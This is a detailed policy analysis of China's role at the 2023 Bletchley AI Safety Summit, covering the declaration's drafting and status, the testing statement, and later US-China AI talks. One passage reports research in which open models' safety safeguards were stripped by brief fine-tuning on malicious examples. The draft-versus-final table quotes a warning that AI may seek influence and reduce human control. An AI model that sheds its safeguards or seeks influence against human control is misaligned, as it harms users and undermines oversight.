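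Wu was a little more specific about risk. He called for a system to test and assess AI according to its level of danger, and for using AI itself to prevent risks. A draft Chinese standard from 11 October gives an idea of what testing meant in China at the time. According to Concordia AI, the draft would have required developers to put 1,000 test questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. They would also have had to sample 4,000 items of training data by hand, of which 96 per cent had to pass. The standard listed 31 security concerns, including discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and content that violated "socialist core values". It did not cover the dangers of frontier AI, though Concordia AI thought regulators could later extend the same approach to them.

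Wu also promised a "people-centred approach" that respected "the rights and interests of humanity". But Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall and Gordon that China used its advanced work on computer vision for surveillance at home, which was "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" it endorsed in international agreements.

#### Equal rights and open release

Wu said that all countries, whatever their "size and scale", had "equal rights to develop and use AI", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. He called for countries to share knowledge about AI and to make the technology available to the public "on open source terms". Open release lets outsiders download a model and run or change it, which helps countries and companies that cannot afford to train their own, as well as developers trying to catch up.

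Wu's call for open-source AI is hard to reconcile with his demand for control. Reports of his speech mention no exception for dangerous models. Once outsiders have a copy of a model, its developer can no longer withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. A team from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, had just shown how easily those safeguards can be removed. The team further trained several open models on only 100 malicious examples, using one hour on a single graphics processor. The models then produced harmful content while remaining largely as useful as before, Concordia AI reported. Two of the model families, InternLM and Baichuan 2, were Chinese.

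#### Developing countries

Wu asked for the Global South to have "more say" in AI governance, according to the China Daily article *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023). CGTN described China itself as a developing country in its account of the delegation's aims. That let Beijing speak for countries with far fewer AI companies than China, although the British government had invited China as a leading AI power.

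The demand was still reasonable at Bletchley Park. Most of the 28 governments there were from richer countries, and only a few, such as Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were from Africa. Wu tied the point to China's offer to help build an international mechanism with broad participation. The summit's guest list was too short for it to be that mechanism, and China had already stated a preference for the UN in the initiative.

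### Was Wu answering American policy?

The analyst Bill Drexel interpreted two parts of Wu's speech as replies to the United States. He told Henshall and Gordon that Wu's statement on equal rights alluded to American restrictions on chip exports. He also thought Wu was defending open release, which benefited China, at a time when some people in the West were turning against it because they feared misuse.

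The reading is persuasive on chips. In the initiative, the sentence on equal rights comes shortly before the objections to coercive measures and disrupted supply chains, and the chip controls were the obvious example of both. Raimondo was on the same stage, so Wu's audience almost certainly saw the connection. But he may have had the 2022 controls in mind. Xi announced the initiative only one day after Washington tightened them, and officials had probably written most of the text by then.

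It is weaker on open release. The American government did not ban companies from releasing their models openly in 2023, and Meta, an American company, was one of the best-known developers to do so. Wu was taking a side in a debate that also divided the West. He could have been addressing poorer countries, which stood to gain from free models, as much as Washington.

Wu was also milder than the initiative he was promoting. The passages reporters quoted include none of its attacks on exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures. He may have said more than they quoted, but the official Chinese account leaves out these complaints too. In translation, he spoke of countries' "size and scale" but dropped the initiative's reference to their "social system", which had made its political point plainer. Beijing probably chose to make its case without starting a quarrel on the first morning.

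### Roundtables and bilateral talks

After the plenary, Zeng chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances in frontier AI. The other chairs included ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain.

The UK government published a summary of each discussion. Zeng's group concluded that frontier systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years earlier, and that further surprises were very likely as investment grew. The group noted that models could also gain new abilities by connecting to other systems, which made it hard to foresee the results before release. It said developers should therefore test new models rigorously in secure conditions, and should not rush because they hoped for benefits.

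The group was more cautious about open release than Vice Minister Wu had been in his speech that morning. It accepted that open models had benefits such as transparency, but warned that nobody could withdraw a dangerous one after release. It called for an open discussion of the balance between risks and benefits. Zeng, a scientist from a Chinese state institution, had therefore presided over a conclusion at odds with Wu's speech. This does not prove a split between Zeng and his government, because officials wrote the summaries from a discussion among many people and did not attribute individual points.

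What Wu or his officials said in these sessions is unknown. The summary of the roundtable on international action, chaired by Carnegie's president, Cuéllar, favoured cooperation "including where political systems and national frameworks differ". It also called for international partnerships to narrow global inequalities. China would have welcomed both ideas, but several other governments in attendance had their own reasons to ask for them, so neither is good evidence of Chinese influence.

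There is even less information about private meetings. Chinese state media announced on the first day that the delegation would hold bilateral talks with "relevant countries". A photo caption from the state news agency Xinhua, printed in *Global forum on AI addresses ethics, sovereignty concerns* (2023) in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, describes the talks in the past tense. Neither account names the countries or the subjects, so it is unclear whether Wu and Raimondo spoke offstage.

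### What the official Chinese account left out

The official account for Chinese readers differed somewhat from Wu's speech. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) gives most space to equality, development and the representation of poorer countries. It refers to stronger "technology risk management and control" but omits Wu's call for open release and his statement that AI must always remain under human control. It instead includes Xi's three earlier initiatives on development, security and civilisation, which the agency says China is willing to implement with all sides.

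Xinhua called the summit "an important platform for dialogue", a polite description that did not imply any authority to make rules. Its account did not mention the Bletchley Declaration. Gale and Xing reported the declaration in China Daily, and Huanqiu's article described its warnings about catastrophic risk at length, so Beijing was not hiding it. Xinhua's omission fits an account written to show China presenting its own proposals, in which a text drafted by the British had no obvious place.

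## What did China sign in the Bletchley Declaration?

China agreed to a short, non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI, along with the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) states that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that their developers have a special responsibility for safety. The governments also said they would study the risks together, set their own policies and meet again.

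### The main provisions

The Bletchley Declaration describes frontier AI in nearly the same terms as Britain's introduction to the summit, as models at least as capable as the best existing ones. On a strict reading, this description covered few or no Chinese models in November 2023, because China's best models trailed their American rivals by several months.

In the strongest passage, the countries saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of these models. They named two causes, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", both already on the summit's agenda. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was or mention human extinction.

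The countries gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including by testing and evaluating them. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. They did not say that governments would require companies to do any of this.

Their agenda for the future had two parts:

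- The countries would identify risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them.
- Each country would develop its own policies according to risk, working with others "as appropriate". These policies would include more transparency from private developers, tools for safety testing, and more expertise in government.

Finally, the countries supported an international network of research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to "meeting again in 2024". They did not name a host or a specific date in the declaration. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next full one a year later.

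### Affirmations, intentions and obligations

In most of the declaration, the countries "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" or "note" something. By agreeing to these statements, China accepted that some things were true, including that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, and that others were desirable, but it did not promise to do anything about them.

The declaration contains fewer statements of intention. The countries "resolve" to do four things: work together on safe AI, increase their cooperation on frontier risks, support the research network and keep up a global dialogue. These statements commit China politically, in that other governments could fairly criticise it for ignoring them.

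The Bletchley Declaration imposes no legal obligations. It never uses "shall", the usual verb for a duty in a treaty. It uses "must" once, in a remark that safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", without specifying who must consider it. Some form of "appropriate" appears nine times, usually to leave a decision to whoever has to make it. The declaration has no procedure for ratification, reporting, inspection or settling disputes, and no penalties.

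British ministers used firmer language afterwards. Although the countries had not used the word "commit", ministers told Parliament that the declaration had "committed countries to further collaborate" on understanding the risks, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The best official evidence of the declaration's legal status is that the EU, a major signatory, treated the text as non-binding before the summit opened. On 27 October, EU officials asked the member states to approve it under the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments", in the Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023). Every delegation had voted in favour by the deadline three days later, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2023).

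The word "signed" is slightly imprecise. The Australian Government said in the caption to its official photograph of the summit that representatives had "signed the declaration", and most newspapers used the same verb. But the version Britain published has no signatures and ends with a list of the "countries represented".

### What would count as a breach?

The second of the four resolutions comes closest to a promise about frontier AI. In it, the countries resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries, in order to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They would do this through existing international bodies and other initiatives, including future summits.

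Another government would find it hard to show that China had broken this promise. China had done very little with other governments on frontier risks before the summit, so almost any later contact would count as intensified cooperation. The text sets no minimum number of meetings for sustaining that cooperation, and the words "as appropriate" leave China to judge whether to act on a risk.

China could stay away from every later summit without breaching the declaration, because the UN is an existing international body and talks there would satisfy the declaration's wording. China would clearly be in breach only if it stopped discussing frontier AI risks with other governments altogether. Even then, no court or committee would have the authority to rule on the matter, and the other signatories could only protest.

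The declaration did not require China to stop anything it was already doing. If a Chinese company built a model as dangerous as any in the world, skipped the safety tests and released it for anyone to download, the company would have neglected the responsibility the declaration describes, but the Chinese government would not have broken a commitment, because it never undertook to prevent this. The same is true of the United States and its companies.

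### From the October draft to the final text

Britain circulated a draft to attendees about two weeks before the summit. Bloomberg reporters saw a version dated 16 October and quoted parts of it three days later, in an article by Milligan and Deutsch (2023), *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. Comparing their quotations with the final text shows several changes:

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
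|---|---|---|
| Making and using AI safely | AI "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" | AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" |
| Degree of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
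| Developers' systems | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Measuring safety | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

These changes made the text milder, except for "serious", which is arguably stronger than "significant". The draft also called misuse and loss of control the most significant frontier risks, but the final text says only that "substantial risks may arise" from them.

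The most important change was to the passage on control. In the draft, governments would have warned of AI systems that tried to gain influence for themselves. The final wording could cover either such a system or an ordinary malfunction.

Nobody has said publicly who asked for these changes. The Chinese government had little obvious reason to object to a warning about losing control, since its own ethical norms had called for human control of AI in 2021. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission also wanted the summit to address loss of control. American officials may have asked for the changes, since they put more weight on AI's present harms than Sunak did, according to American press coverage cited by Huanqiu. British officials may also have softened the text themselves to avoid an argument.

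Officials finished the wording by 25 October, as planned. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023) lists an EU document of that date containing the "final version of the communiqué". China formally accepted its invitation in the same week. If Chinese officials negotiated over the wording, they must have done so mostly before their government confirmed it would attend. They may instead have received a nearly finished text and found nothing in it worth objecting to. Either way, Wu Zhaohui's speech on 1 November came too late to influence the declaration.

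In October, Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months and an annual report on the state of AI science by experts whom the countries would nominate, but the final declaration includes neither. According to the UK government's summary, the governments welcomed a similar report at the summit, led by Yoshua Bengio, but this was separate from the declaration.

### Wording that made room for China

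The phrase most useful to China was "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which occurs twice. It allowed each country to classify and regulate the risks of AI in its own way, so China could keep a system that concentrated on controlling what chatbots produce. Concordia AI pointed out that China already required companies to register algorithms and undergo security reviews, but that these rules did not focus on frontier safety.

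Other governments needed this flexibility too. The European Union was about to adopt a law that classified AI systems by risk, while the United States relied partly on voluntary commitments from companies. The phrase would probably have been in the declaration even if China had not attended.

The declaration uses the word "inclusive" six times. China had a particular interest in broad participation because it did not belong to the G7 or the OECD. But the declaration also endorses "plurilateral" collaboration, meaning work among a limited group of states. China thus accepted a text that allowed for collaboration within the Western groups it had just criticised in its Global AI Governance Initiative.

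A paragraph on development also suited Beijing. The signatories welcomed policies to help poorer countries build AI capacity and mentioned "bridging the digital divide". Wu made similar requests in his speech. But India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had the same interest, so the paragraph is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

China did not get everything it wanted. The declaration does not mention an equal right to develop AI, the open release of models or restrictions on chip exports. The UN appears only in the name of its Sustainable Development Goals, although China wanted it to be the main place for discussing how to govern AI.

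### Human rights and privacy

The human rights language fits Chinese practice least well, because China's government used AI to watch the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The countries mention human rights three times. They welcome existing efforts to protect these rights, hope that AI will help people to enjoy them, and recognise that their protection "needs to be addressed", along with fairness, transparency and privacy.

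China could sign the declaration without conceding much. The declaration does not name surveillance as a risk, say who should address the protection of rights, or mention democracy or the rule of law. Those subjects came up elsewhere at the summit. The UK government recorded that Britain "and other nations" had welcomed a planned Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it did not attribute that view to everyone present.

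The request for transparency was also easy to accept, because the countries asked for "context-appropriate" openness and did not say who should receive the information. A Chinese company could plausibly claim to have met the request by reporting to its own regulator and publishing nothing.

### 28 or 29 signatories?

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration, for a total of 29 signatories. Henshall and Gordon incorrectly gave the number of countries as 29.

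British officials caused some of the confusion about the number of signatories. The UK Government's press release said that 28 countries "as well as the EU" had agreed to the declaration, but also that the 28 included the EU. The list at the end of the declaration also leaves the count unclear, because it places the European Union alphabetically between China and France, and a note explains that "countries" can include international organisations. *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), by the lawyer Eoghan O'Keeffe, gives a third figure of 27 countries including the EU, which does not match the list however it is counted.

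New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Since then the total has been 29 countries and the EU.

### What was the signature worth at the time?

People who thought the declaration important mostly pointed to who had signed it. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* quotes Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre, who called it "very significant" that the two biggest technology powers had put aside their differences. Sunak was more restrained. Concordia AI reported that he told Elon Musk China had ended up signing the same text as everyone else, "which is a good start".

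The Bletchley Declaration appears to be the first text in which China and the United States agreed that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. Some broader claims about it are wrong. Sim described it as the first international agreement that both countries had signed since a 2018 pact on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, but in February 2023 both had endorsed a call to action on military AI at a summit in The Hague, which was no less binding than the Bletchley text. Huanqiu called the declaration the first global statement on AI, but UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, already had a recommendation on AI ethics.

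That agreement meant Chinese scholars could cite a position their own government had endorsed when discussing the risks of frontier AI. Later in November, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued against treating all AI as dangerous but accepted that the frontier carried particular risks, and cited the declaration's signatories in support (*Fears over AI dangers are hindering the chance*). The agreement would also make it harder for Beijing to dismiss catastrophic risk as a Western pretext.

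Sceptics were more interested in what the countries had agreed to do. O'Keeffe thought the declaration was an important step but lacked "legislative teeth", and ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported calls for more specific terms. In the briefing *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*, Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, said that Britain had settled for the "lowest common denominator" so that countries with very different values could take part. The briefing also noted that the science ministry, which represented China at the summit, did not handle the testing, auditing or certification of AI models. Other parts of the Chinese government would have had to do much of the work that the declaration described.

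The declaration contains none of the measures that Chinese and Western scientists had called for in their statement at Ditchley Park. The scientists wanted governments to require the registration of models above a certain level of capability, along with independent audits. They also wanted governments to agree on red lines and shut down any system that crossed them, and to see at least a third of AI research funding go to safety and governance. Governments can rarely go as far as scientists, but they could have adopted a weak version of one of these measures.

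Not everyone concerned about extreme risks was disappointed. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one contributor graded the wording "maybe B+", noted that it did not mention an AI takeover, and was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries that signed. The journalist David Meyer took a similar view in Meyer (2023), *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*.

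A deeper disagreement was over whether China and the United States could cooperate on AI safety while competing elsewhere. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought they could. He told Henshall and Gordon that Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1968 to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons without having good relations. Bill Drexel was doubtful. He said American diplomats had often tried to keep shared problems such as climate change and space debris separate from the wider rivalry, but believed that China kept putting the rivalry first. He also thought that American policy on chips was "close to economic war". The declaration could not settle this argument because it did not require either government to give up anything in the rivalry.

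Several enthusiastic accounts credited the declaration with more than it contained. The South China Morning Post carried a report that the signatories saw a need for a common approach to oversight, although they had expressly allowed for different ones. Cuéllar mistakenly believed that China had agreed to testing before release. The legal scholar Li Zonghui said in Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) that the future model for addressing AI risks had "officially been formed", but the declaration contains no such model.

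China's signature was useful as a public record of its position but did little to constrain its actions. Beijing had already called for human control of AI, but stating the danger jointly with Washington was new. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, defended the invitation while conceding that Liz Truss might well be right that China would not abide by what it agreed. That concern mattered less for this declaration because it required very little of China.

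## Was China excluded from the second day?

China was not part of Rishi Sunak's talks with leaders and AI companies on 2 November 2023, but Wu Zhaohui probably attended a separate meeting of ministers that day. The British government did not announce his presence and declined to discuss it afterwards. China is absent from the safety testing statement that came from Sunak's talks, but Britain counted it among the countries that agreed that day to support a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI.

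### Conflicting reports

A week before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would take part in the first day but "not be invited to the second". The Guardian reported the same, but also said that British officials had agreed to let the Chinese officials attend both days. On 2 November, the summit's second day, the news site Rappler reported that China "was not present".

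The next day, China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended after all. The Reuters report, which Kontan carried, called the event a "top-level ministerial meeting". Britain had not listed China among the day's "like-minded" participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. When Reuters asked why, the ministry referred Reuters to the British department in charge. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries' participation.

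The evidence that Wu attended therefore comes mainly from his own ministry, which had a motive to say he did. Chinese state newspapers had demanded full participation in September, and a report that Britain had shut China out for a day would have been embarrassing. But Britain and many other delegations knew who had been in the room and could easily have contradicted a false claim, and no public denial has surfaced.

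Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) covers Wu's speech and some planned bilateral talks but does not mention a ministerial meeting on the second day. The article came out on the morning of that day, 2 November, so the omission is not evidence against the ministry's account.

Two later commentaries have China present on both days but differ on which meetings it attended. Horsfall wrote that Chinese officials had not been invited to "a public meeting on the safety and security risks from AI". *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) places Wu at the "closed-door government leaders' meetings", which would put him in the talks Britain had reserved for its partners.

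### Sunak's sessions and Donelan's

The official programme could reconcile most of these accounts. The UK government scheduled Sunak's small group "in parallel" with a meeting at which Michelle Donelan would "reconvene international counterparts to agree next steps". "Reconvene" suggests that she would meet the ministers who had attended the first day, including Wu.

Sunak's part of the day had two sessions, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). The first was about international priorities for the next five years. The newspaper listed the United States, the European Union, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations among those attending, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. In the second, academics, civil society groups and the heads of leading AI companies joined to discuss testing models before release.

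Less is known about the ministerial meetings. The UK government published summaries of three roundtables held on 2 November but named only the chairs. Donelan chaired one called "Creating actions and next steps for future collaboration", and she and James Cleverly chaired another with the same title. Both match the programme's description of her meetings. Oliver Dowden chaired the third, on priorities up to 2028. It had the same subject as Sunak's first session and may have been part of it.

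Wu probably attended one or both of Donelan's roundtables while Sunak met a smaller group elsewhere. This is an inference, since neither government has said which meeting Wu attended. Matt Clifford came closest to confirming it in his evidence to MPs, when he described a parallel meeting for ministers from all the countries. His account shows that China was eligible to attend, but not that Wu did.

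The topics discussed at Donelan's own roundtable also support the inference. Participants concluded that countries should nominate representatives to an expert panel for the new scientific report. Britain announced that day that all the countries at the summit, including China, supported this report, so there was an obvious reason for a Chinese minister to attend. The other topics, such as election disinformation and deepfakes, were no more sensitive than those Wu's delegation could discuss on the first day.

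Most of the press accounts fit this explanation. Reuters wrote of a "ministerial" meeting but did not mention that two sets of talks ran at once, which made Wu's absence from the photograph look stranger than it was. Horsfall's version also fits if he meant Sunak's talks, though these were private. Rappler's statement that China was absent would be a natural mistake for anyone who had seen only the public events.

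The report by Forrest and Devlin is harder to reconcile. They knew that Donelan would lead ministerial meetings on the second day but wrote that China would miss the entire day. Britain may have changed its plans in the final week, but the programme had included the parallel meeting since 16 October. More likely, the reporters applied the rule for Sunak's group to the whole day. Their article also says the summit's first day was a Thursday, but it was a Wednesday.

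Hall and Ray's account does not fit at all and is probably wrong about the meeting. They gave no source for it, and they may have taken the phrase from the Reuters report, which had already appeared under a headline about a "leaders' AI meeting".

Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended the final closed session with Sunak, the American vice president Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. He recalled that they discussed, among other questions, how best to engage countries around the world, "including China", in productive talks on AI policy. This suggests that no Chinese vice minister was present, since it would have been an odd subject to raise in front of one.

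### What did the testing statement contain?

Sunak's talks produced the safety testing statement, which Britain issued as chair. The UK government listed the governments that backed it as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. It also listed ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company is on the list, although Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit.

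The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of AI models for risks to national security, safety and society. The governments' part in this had four main elements:

- They recognised a growing role in seeing that frontier models developed in their own countries undergo external evaluation, both before and after release.
- They planned to invest in public bodies able to test models, "depending on their circumstances".
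- They planned to share results, where this was safe, with other countries where a developer would release the model.
- They planned to work towards common testing methods and, "in due course", common standards.

Developers remained responsible for devising and carrying out their own safety tests. They also agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next versions of their models, according to the UK government's summary of the summit.

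Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" and said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. The agreement gave outsiders a recognised role, but it set no minimum standard for a test and gave no government the power to stop a company from releasing a model that failed. In its summary, the British government described the agreement more firmly, as one on "state-led testing" of new models before their release.

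Sunak credited the agreement to his and Harris's decision to establish AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The British institute's first task was to have a process ready for evaluating the models due in 2024.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the agreement relatively thin on detail and described it as one between "a western subset" of the governments and "American Big Tech". That description is slightly too narrow, because the group included three Asian countries and a French company, Mistral AI.

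China's absence from the testing statement was not unusual, since 18 of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration are missing from it. The others include India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and Ukraine. Britain had picked a small group of countries with frontier developers, close security ties or both.

The wording would nevertheless have made it hard for China to join later. Governments were to cooperate with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China had the capabilities, but few of the listed governments would have said its interests aligned with theirs. The participants did hope to expand their cooperation to "further countries", though they singled out only developing countries for help with testing. China would also have received little from the promise to share results with countries where a developer planned to release a model, because Western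 AI companies did not serve Chinese customers.

### The mistaken claim that China joined

The testing statement does not include China, Brazil, India or Indonesia. The UK government attributed the agreement only to "a number of countries" and AI companies, and Rappler reported on the day that China "did not put its name to the agreement on testing". Cuéllar, writing on 9 November, nevertheless counted all four countries among the signatories of a "joint commitment on predeployment testing", which he attributed to 28 governments and leading AI companies.

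He seems to have combined two documents. China was among the 28 countries that backed the Bletchley Declaration, but no companies did, and governments did not agree in it to test models. The testing statement included companies and a plan for testing, but only ten countries and the EU joined it. His mistake is surprising because he attended the closing session, but he was writing a commentary on the whole summit rather than a record of who had agreed to what.

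The UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) made it easy for others to make the same mistake. Its headline points credit the plan to senior representatives from "leading AI nations". British ministers had spent six weeks defending China's invitation on the grounds that it was a leading AI nation, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that China was included. The release carries supportive comments from governments, including those of Japan, Germany and Singapore, but none from China.

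Donelan's department was even vaguer in its written statement to Parliament on 9 November. It said that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed measures including a joint agreement on testing. It later referred to "participating countries" without listing them, so MPs could not tell from the statement alone that China had stayed outside the agreement.

### The "State of the Science" report

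China was included in the other main agreement of 2 November. The UK government's *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), a short statement by the chair, announced that "the countries represented at Bletchley Park" would support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The attached list of 29 countries and the EU includes China.

Sunak had proposed such a report in his speech at the Royal Society a week earlier, taking the UN's climate science panel as his model. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it and promised to provide the secretariat. A group of academics would write it, with advice from a panel of representatives nominated by the countries at the summit and other partners. They were to publish it before the next summit.

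Britain limited the report to summarising existing research and identifying where more was needed. The report would not produce new findings or recommend any policy or regulation. A government could support it without opening its companies' models to foreign inspectors or agreeing on how to regulate them. This made the report much easier than joint testing for Britain to offer and for China to accept.

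Sunak said in his closing speech that "every country has committed to nominate experts". If China did, this was its most specific commitment at Bletchley Park, more definite than anything in the declaration. But the evidence that China agreed comes from British documents, and the chair's statement records only that the countries agreed to support the report. Chinese experts did later contribute to the report, which supports the British account.

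### Why did Britain leave China out of Sunak's talks?

Dowden gave the only ministerial explanation at the time, telling Bloomberg TV on the first day of the summit that like-minded countries would be working together in "some sessions", so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters quoted this as a possible reason for Britain's silence about Wu, but it is better evidence about the guest list. Dowden spoke the day before Sunak's talks, so Britain must have planned the exclusion in advance. His reference to "some sessions" rather than the whole day again fits the idea of two parallel meetings.

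In his answer, he did not explain why those sessions had to be for like-minded countries. Rappler reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended that day, so the group was not made up purely of allies.

National security is a better reason, at least for the session on testing. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities shows what it could do if misused and how well its safeguards work. Britain would not have wanted to discuss this in detail with a government it suspected of cyber attacks and espionage. The statement lists national security first among the risks, which fits Clifford's evidence that the organisers had ruled out discussing such tests with China.

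This reason is less convincing for the session on the next five years. Dowden's roundtable may have been part of that session, and its published summary covers skills, public trust, medicine and climate emergencies. Nothing in the summary looks too sensitive for a Chinese official to hear. Britain may have left China out because it wanted the same group for both of Sunak's sessions, or because leaders would talk more freely among partners.

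Reuters also suggested that protocol played a part, because Wu was junior to the others. Harris, von der Leyen and Meloni certainly outranked him. *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) shows that Sunak had personally invited Singapore's prime minister, who joined by video. Rank could explain why Wu was not in the group photograph, but not why the testing statement includes no Chinese company. It is also an unlikely reason for a plan Britain made before it knew whom Beijing would send.

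The last suggestion, that Britain wanted to show a united front and China had not backed the agreement on testing, probably confuses cause and effect. It would be right only if Britain had asked China to join and China had refused. Reuters' wording gives that impression, as it reported that the Chinese ministry "declined to say why China did not agree to the proposal". But no source shows that Britain put the proposal to Beijing, and Clifford's evidence suggests that it did not. If he was right, China did not back the agreement because Britain had kept it out of the negotiations.

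None of these reasons explains why Britain would not acknowledge Wu's presence at the ministerial meeting. Sunak could have done so on 2 November, when a journalist asked him at a news conference why he had excluded China from the final day. According to Kontan, he did not answer directly but said he had achieved the outcome he wanted, with China engaged in the process. He also repeated a point from his closing speech, that some people had opposed inviting China, others had said no agreement with it was possible, and "both were wrong".

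If Wu had spent part of that day with Donelan, Sunak could have corrected the journalist and strengthened his own case for engagement. But he may not have known the details of a meeting he did not attend, or he may have preferred to let his party's critics believe that China had left after the first day.

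## What has followed from China's participation?

In the week of the summit, three researchers told TIME magazine what they expected of China and AI. Jeffrey Ding thought that Chinese companies might soon catch up with their American rivals. Bill Drexel doubted that the two governments would cooperate, while Robert Trager thought they could wherever their interests overlapped. Ding has proved largely right, and events in 2026 fit Trager's view better than Drexel's. The summit played only a modest part in these outcomes. It directly caused one later development, an international scientific report with Chinese contributors, and contributed to several others.

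### Three predictions from November 2023

Ding, a professor at George Washington University, told Henshall and Gordon that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's Ernie Bot even on Chinese prompts. He thought this could change soon because Chinese companies were investing heavily.

By the end of 2024, the benchmark gap between American and Chinese models had nearly closed on Stanford's figures, though Epoch AI's index still shows Chinese models several months behind. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, which Singer and colleagues say shook financial markets and confirmed that China's best models could compete globally. This progress did not result from the Bletchley summit, but it strengthens the British government's argument that any approach to AI safety had to include China.

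Drexel warned that anyone who thought the summit was bringing the two countries together on AI would "miss the forest for the trees". He expected even narrow cooperation to be difficult. Trager thought future summits might become a useful place for cooperation, alongside the G7 and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. He also questioned the hope he saw in the American government that export controls would be enough to govern AI.

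DeepSeek's success gives some support to Trager's doubt about export controls, but it does not show that the controls failed, since Chinese developers might have advanced faster without them. The US government's later decision to seek talks with China is better evidence for that doubt, because it would have had less reason to talk if it thought the controls were enough.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

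Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California two weeks after the summit. Officials held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun Chenghao, 2026), published by Tsinghua University, says that the officials discussed the risks of AI and its global governance, and that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments.

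It did not last long. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025, Drexel's view seemed right. Singer and colleagues saw little prospect that month of the two governments working together on catastrophic risks, and noted that the US government had put the Beijing Academy of AI, one of China's main centres for safety research, on its list of restricted entities.

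During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The need for a new agreement suggests that the Geneva talks had lapsed. By early September, officials were preparing for a meeting at which the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

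Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The two countries agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Nine days later, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that Beijing was willing to continue the talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

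An alert system is the sort of narrow cooperation that Drexel thought would be difficult. It is still a proposal, and Lim and Kok describe deep mistrust, including accusations that AI technology has been stolen, so Drexel's doubts could still prove right. But the two governments made the proposal while competing fiercely over AI, as Trager had said they could.

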